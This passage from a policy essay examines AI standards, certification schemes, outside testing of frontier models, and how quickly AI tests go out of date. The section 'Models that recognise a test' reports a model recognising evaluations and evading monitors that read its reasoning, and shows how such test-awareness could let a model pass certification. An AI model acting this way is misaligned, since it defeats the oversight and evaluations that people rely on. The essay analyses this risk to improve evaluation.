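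The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received the second complaint in July 2025. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the complainant argued that big technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that its membership and minutes were secret. The complainant had already asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

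The inquiry ended on November 25, 2026 without a finding of maladministration by the European Commission. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But taking part doesn't guarantee equal influence, and outsiders can't judge the balance without knowing who the other experts work for.

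Companies know the most about how their systems fail, so industry involvement alone is not evidence of a bad standard. But the public can't follow JTC 21's arguments the way outside cryptographers could follow the AES competition.

### A model of compliance without safety

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model to show how an AI vendor could satisfy a certification requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. The vendor decides how easy its system will be to audit and how much effort to put into prevention. A business that buys the system then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor risks a penalty only if harm occurs and somebody has evidence.

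The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to meet the certification requirement, because going further would cost money and make a penalty more likely. A customer that can't easily leave the vendor gains little from discovering problems, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to be penalized and puts less effort into preventing problems. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

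In their example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring without prevention, and each point of preventive effort lowers that chance by one percentage point. The auditability requirement is 0.2. If customers don't monitor at all, the vendor's best choice is

effort = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18,

so the chance of harm falls only to 42%.

| Setting | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| No monitoring by customers | 42% |
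| Leaving the vendor is very costly | 37% |
| Leaving is much cheaper | 27% |
| Leaving is much cheaper and independent auditors are strong | 0% |

Independent audits have the larger effect. In this example, strong enough audits eliminate the harm however costly it is to leave the vendor.

The percentages are illustrations, not estimates from real vendors. The model has one vendor and one period, so it leaves out competition and reputation, both of which could push a vendor to do more. Burnat and Davidson use "lock-in" to mean the customer's switching cost, not the persistence of an outdated standard. They take the certification requirement as given and don't ask who sets or updates it. The paper therefore supports the worry that a certificate can coexist with poor safety, but it doesn't show that the AI Act's standards will become entrenched. In the model, a stricter requirement leads to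 more prevention, so failing to raise it as technology improves would mean forgoing some prevention.

### Whether process standards age slowly

Defenders of the Act can reply that a standard for procedures goes out of date more slowly than a standard for results. Bisconti and Galisai's proposal suggests this argument, though they don't make it directly. They want general AI standards to specify how makers manage risks, run tests and record evidence, and to leave the pass marks to standards for each sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

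AI tests age so fast that a rule requiring hiring software to score 90% on a named test could be obsolete within a year or two. The rule could remain useful for much longer if it instead required the maker to list the likely failures, test for each one, report the uncertainty and repeat the work after retraining. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that standards require makers to refresh their collections of simulated attacks periodically, so that the tests change without any change to the standard.

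This is a good reason to expect less trouble from EN 18286 than from a fixed test. It is a weaker reason for the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which need specific methods for two laboratories to reach the same result. Leaving the pass marks to each sector moves part of the problem to another set of standards, which somebody must also keep up to date. A company can also follow a procedure carefully and still produce a poor system. If assessors mainly check that the risk list exists, the standard may not improve safety much, even if it stays current for 20 years.

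### Whether delay prevented early entrenchment

The delay in the standards limited entrenchment to some extent, because no maker can build its product around a standard that doesn't exist. If CEN and CENELEC had met the April 2025 deadline, they would have finished before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were in wide use. The 2026 amendment added a list of technologies for which outside bodies can seek authorisation, and the list includes agentic AI. The standards bodies could account for agents much more easily in drafts still open to comment in 2026 than in standards that companies had already adopted.

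But the delay makes people who apply for jobs or loans wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and every system launched in the meantime can keep its exemption if its design doesn't change significantly. The delay may thus have kept an early test from becoming entrenched while allowing more untested systems to stay in use. JTC 21 kept drafting throughout rather than waiting for better science, and now has to finish quickly, with some objections deferred to a second version.

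The EU could have had most of the same flexibility by publishing modest first standards on time and citing them for, say, three years. Makers would have known from the start that they would have to switch to a new version, and the Commission could have accepted both versions during the changeover. CEN and CENELEC's promise to begin the second versions at once is a step in that direction, but it doesn't set a date after which the first versions will no longer be accepted.

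## Tests and certificates for general-purpose AI

Companies can already get certificates for how they manage AI, even without EU standards for general-purpose models. US legislators and AI developers have also proposed schemes that would examine the models themselves. All of these depend on tests that may go out of date much faster than a car emissions test or a hurricane model.

### Certifying a company or a product

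ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

Such a certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. That standard governs how a company works, whereas rules for AI must also cover how a product behaves, including how it answers prompts that no certifier tried.

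Good procedures can also disappear when a company's priorities change. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. The paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, proposes private certificates based on how a product affects people when it is in use. An independent body would check for benefits as well as harms and keep collecting evidence after release.

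The paper argues that investors need this kind of signal. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, but the problem is plausible because outsiders can't easily tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful.

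However, evidence about outcomes takes time to collect. If a certifier needs a full school year to find out whether an AI tutor helps pupils, the maker will probably have replaced the underlying model before the results arrive, so the certificate would describe a product that is no longer sold.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut plans to try out independent verification of AI models from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five private organisations as verifiers. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk and what result a model must achieve. For example, an organisation might verify that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines in fewer than one in 10,000 relevant conversations.

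Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer sued over an injury or property damage may present the verification as evidence if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. This is a much smaller privilege than the EU's presumption of conformity, so it should put less pressure on developers to stick to one method.

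Under the act, applicants propose the safety goals and the department decides whom to approve. Five organisations could therefore work with five definitions of acceptable risk, and a developer could pick the easiest to meet, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes this approach, nevertheless describes the state as setting the goals.

An earlier version of the pilot gave the state more control. The department would have signed a memorandum with each organisation that fixed its scope and minimum standards, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Under the final law, the organisations set their own minimum standards. They can therefore replace an outdated test without renegotiating with the state, but can also weaken a test.

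A verification has no fixed term. The organisation must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it. Without such a change, a model could keep its verification until the pilot ends, even if researchers have found new ways to make it misbehave, unless the organisation's own monitoring rules require a reassessment.

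The act protects better against bad verifiers than against outdated verifications. The commissioner can drop a verifier if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the failure reflects a serious fault in the verifier's methods. The department must evaluate the whole pilot by the end of 2028, and the pilot lapses in 2031 unless legislators extend it.

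### Outside testing of the most advanced models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside testing to be compulsory for companies that build the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

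Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and use at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the reports would come at least every six months, and the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one.

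| Scheme | What it examines | How it is renewed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures | Yearly audits, full renewal after three years | In use |
| Digital Trust Council's certificate | A deployed product and its effects | Continuing evidence from real use | Proposed |
| Connecticut's pilot | An AI model | Reassessment after a material change, no fixed term | Starts in October 2027 |
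| Anthropic's June framework | A developer's most advanced models and its handling of risk | Risk reports at least every six months | Proposed |

Whether compulsory testing constrains developers depends on the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another plan, under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Such a deadline prevents the long queues that build up for certified encryption software. But if the centre has too few staff to finish on time, developers can release models without a completed evaluation.

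An evaluator with good access may still be unable to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a non-profit evaluator, found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons, and a rival evaluator can't use them to design a better test.

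### How fast the tests age

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores are too high to distinguish strong models from one another. If a regulator had proposed a rule based on this tier at its launch and spent a year consulting on it, the test would have been nearly useless by the time the rule took effect.

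Many safety tests fail in a different way. A developer may argue that its model is safe because it can't carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. Once models can do the task, the test is still accurate, but its result no longer supports that argument. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, which requires another kind of test.

METR tracks AI progress by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Its staff give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

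At that pace, growth over *m* months is a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). The last column below instead uses a doubling time of four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart.

| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year certificate | 3.3 | 10 times | 8 times |
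| A two-year cycle, like Florida's for hurricane models | 6.7 | about 100 times | 64 times |
| A three-year certificate, as under ISO/IEC 42001 | 10 | about 1,000 times | about 500 times |
| Connecticut's 42-month pilot | 11.7 | about 3,250 times | about 1,450 times |

These figures describe the best models available. A certified model that its developer leaves unchanged does not itself become ten times as capable in a year, although better software around it may help it do more. The growth matters more when the certifier will apply the same test to the next version, or when a company certificate stays valid while the company releases several new models.

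Suppose a company gets a three-year certificate for its procedures when its best model can do a task that takes a person 27 hours. If the trend continued, the company's newest model could do a task of more than 27,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work, before the certificate expired. Procedures that suited the first model, such as having an employee review each finished task, would not work for the second.

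### Why longer tasks do not mean equally greater risk

The time horizon measures capability, mostly in software. The harm a model does also depends on its safeguards, who can use it and what they let it do, so harm does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks the model can handle. A hiring system's bias against older applicants, for example, may not change at all as its time horizon grows. The measure also counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for many uses.

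Progress has been slower on work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this works less well where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

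The trend could therefore slow down if the remaining obstacles are mostly matters of judgement, but it could also speed up. According to the same article, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. The three-year figure is especially uncertain, since lengthening the doubling time by less than two weeks would halve it. But even on the slower trend, most certificates would be out of date before they expired.

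The failure to design useful evaluations means certifiers still need people to write replacement tests. The supply of good tests may therefore grow much more slowly than the abilities they are meant to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also lose its value when the model detects it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document about the model's risks and testing, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

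These findings make good results harder to interpret, though they don't prove that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI also reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Some of that improvement may have come from a model recognising the simulation, and the score alone can't show how much.

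Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but in 1% of cases it recognises as tests, and a certificate requires a measured rate below 2%. If the model recognises half the test cases, its measured rate is 5.5% and it fails. If a later version recognises 90% of them, its measured rate is 1.9% and it passes, although it misbehaves just as often in ordinary use.

An AI model can learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test. A fixed test makes this easier because its questions and typical wording get into public papers and then into training data, so each new model has more examples to learn from. A certifier can make a test harder to recognise by writing new cases for every round, keeping them secret and basing them on records of real use.

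Monitoring a model after release avoids much of the problem, because the evidence comes from ordinary use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report METR's view that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold its developer to account. They also point out that the United States has no general requirement for companies that use AI to check whether it still performs as it did when they approved it.

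### The case for waiting

Current evaluation methods may be too immature for official approval. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, cite researchers who think current benchmarks are poorly suited to showing how safe generative AI is in real use. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4's passing score on the US bar exam, which made headlines even though passing the exam is not the same as practising law. A regulator that certified models on tests like this would officially endorse results that may mean little.

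Abdu and Jacobs also worry about who writes the tests, because the companies that build and sell AI design and promote many of them. These companies use the tests both as advertising and as arguments for or against regulation. Companies and officials often describe such tests as standards, even though one developer can create a benchmark on its own. A standard in the usual sense comes from agreement among experts in a field, usually with approval from a recognised body.

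If a regulator adopts a company's own test, that company starts with an advantage because it already has the software and trained staff, and has probably adjusted its models to do well on it. Wasi and colleagues warn that established firms can capture technical standards and that small firms may be unable to afford compliance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

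The charge has some force, since Anthropic already does part of what Amodei wants the law to require. But an outside evaluation costs little compared with the billions of dollars such a company spends on training. The cost would matter far more to a start-up that had to meet the same rules for a modest product, so the danger depends largely on whom the law covers.

Certification also creates auditors who profit from the approved method. An organisation that has built a test and trained its staff to run it will lose money if the regulator switches to a better one. It may also hesitate to fail a client. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If five auditors shared those clients equally, each would lose all its income from this work if its one client left. The institute suggests that, with so few developers to examine, a government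 evaluator could be both quicker and more independent than a new private industry.

### The case for starting early

If regulators wait, developers' own evaluations will probably serve as the standard in the meantime. Amodei describes how one company's practices spread to others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

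This may well be a good practice, but it moved from one company's promise to a government document within months, without the public comment that standards bodies normally require. Companies can still shape the rules while governments wait for the science to mature.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues add an economic reason for acting early. If buyers can't recognise a trustworthy product, its maker can't charge more for it and has little reason to pay for safety work. A careful company may even hurt itself by publishing its own test results, because competitors and people who sue it can use every weakness it admits. A company that publishes nothing avoids this risk. An independent certificate could reward the careful company without exposing all of its findings.

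Starting early also gives an evaluator experience. An agency that waits until the tests are mature to hire specialists will be short of staff when its decisions begin to matter. Connecticut's pilot could at least show which harms private organisations can measure, whether developers volunteer and how often a verified model needs reassessment.

The immaturity of testing methods is a strong argument against writing a particular test into law, but a much weaker one against requiring some form of outside testing. Company benchmarks have faults, but a company can drop one whenever it wants, while replacing an official test may take years. The main drawback of waiting for better methods is that nobody independent checks the models in the meantime. An unofficial benchmark could also become impossible to remove, but that is less likely.

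### Fixed targets and replaceable tests

One proposed remedy is to write the desired outcome into law and leave the choice of test to somebody who can change it quickly. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the targets.

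Hadfield has welcomed Connecticut's pilot as a working version of the concept. Unlike the concept, the pilot doesn't require developers to take part, and it lets the private organisations propose the targets as well as the tests. A developer that expects to fail can stay out, and an organisation that wants clients can propose a target those clients already meet.

The approach works best for harms that are common enough to count. For example, if the target is a maximum error rate for an AI system that answers questions about medicines, the government can check a sample of answers every month. A private regulator can then replace its test as often as it likes, because the target and the government's monthly check stay the same.

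Rare disasters are much harder, because a few years without one prove little, as with hurricane forecasts. Suppose a regulator's clients have a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, ten times the legal limit. They still have a 35% chance of going a decade without one. For risks like these, the government has to examine the regulator's methods, which brings back the original problem of deciding which tests are good enough.

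Wasi and colleagues propose attaching a machine-readable label to each model to record its results for bias, its energy use and the origin of its data. Each label would state which version of the format it follows, and developers could add modules for particular industries. Buyers could then ask for a newer version and still read old labels. The format would be easy to extend, but choosing its basic measures early could still direct attention to those three subjects and away from others, such as whether a model deceives its users.

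### Whether any AI test is already hard to replace

Tests without official backing have been easy to change so far. Epoch revised FrontierMath's hardest tier and later declared it saturated, without needing a regulator's consent for either step. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks when its old set became too easy, although its original time-horizon chart had become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Evaluators have made such changes even though they make old and new results harder to compare.

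Standards for company procedures change more slowly. Nine years passed between the 2013 and 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and certified companies then had three years to switch. Wasi and colleagues describe how companies also came to use the standard to organise their compliance with EU data protection law. If ISO/IEC 42001 followed the same schedule, its first edition could remain in use until 2035.

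There are early signs that laws will favour existing frameworks. Applicants under Connecticut's act are asked to describe, where appropriate, how their methods align with guidance from bodies such as NIST, the International Organization for Standardization or the engineering association IEEE. The preference is mild. An organisation with a new method can still apply, but it has to explain more than one that follows a familiar framework.

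Purchasing rules could have a stronger effect. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a practical requirement for many suppliers after a US executive order and later government purchasing rules. Large customers could make ISO/IEC 42001 just as hard to avoid by asking every AI supplier for a certificate. That would be entrenchment only if a better standard were available, and nobody has yet shown that the existing frameworks are preventing the adoption of one.
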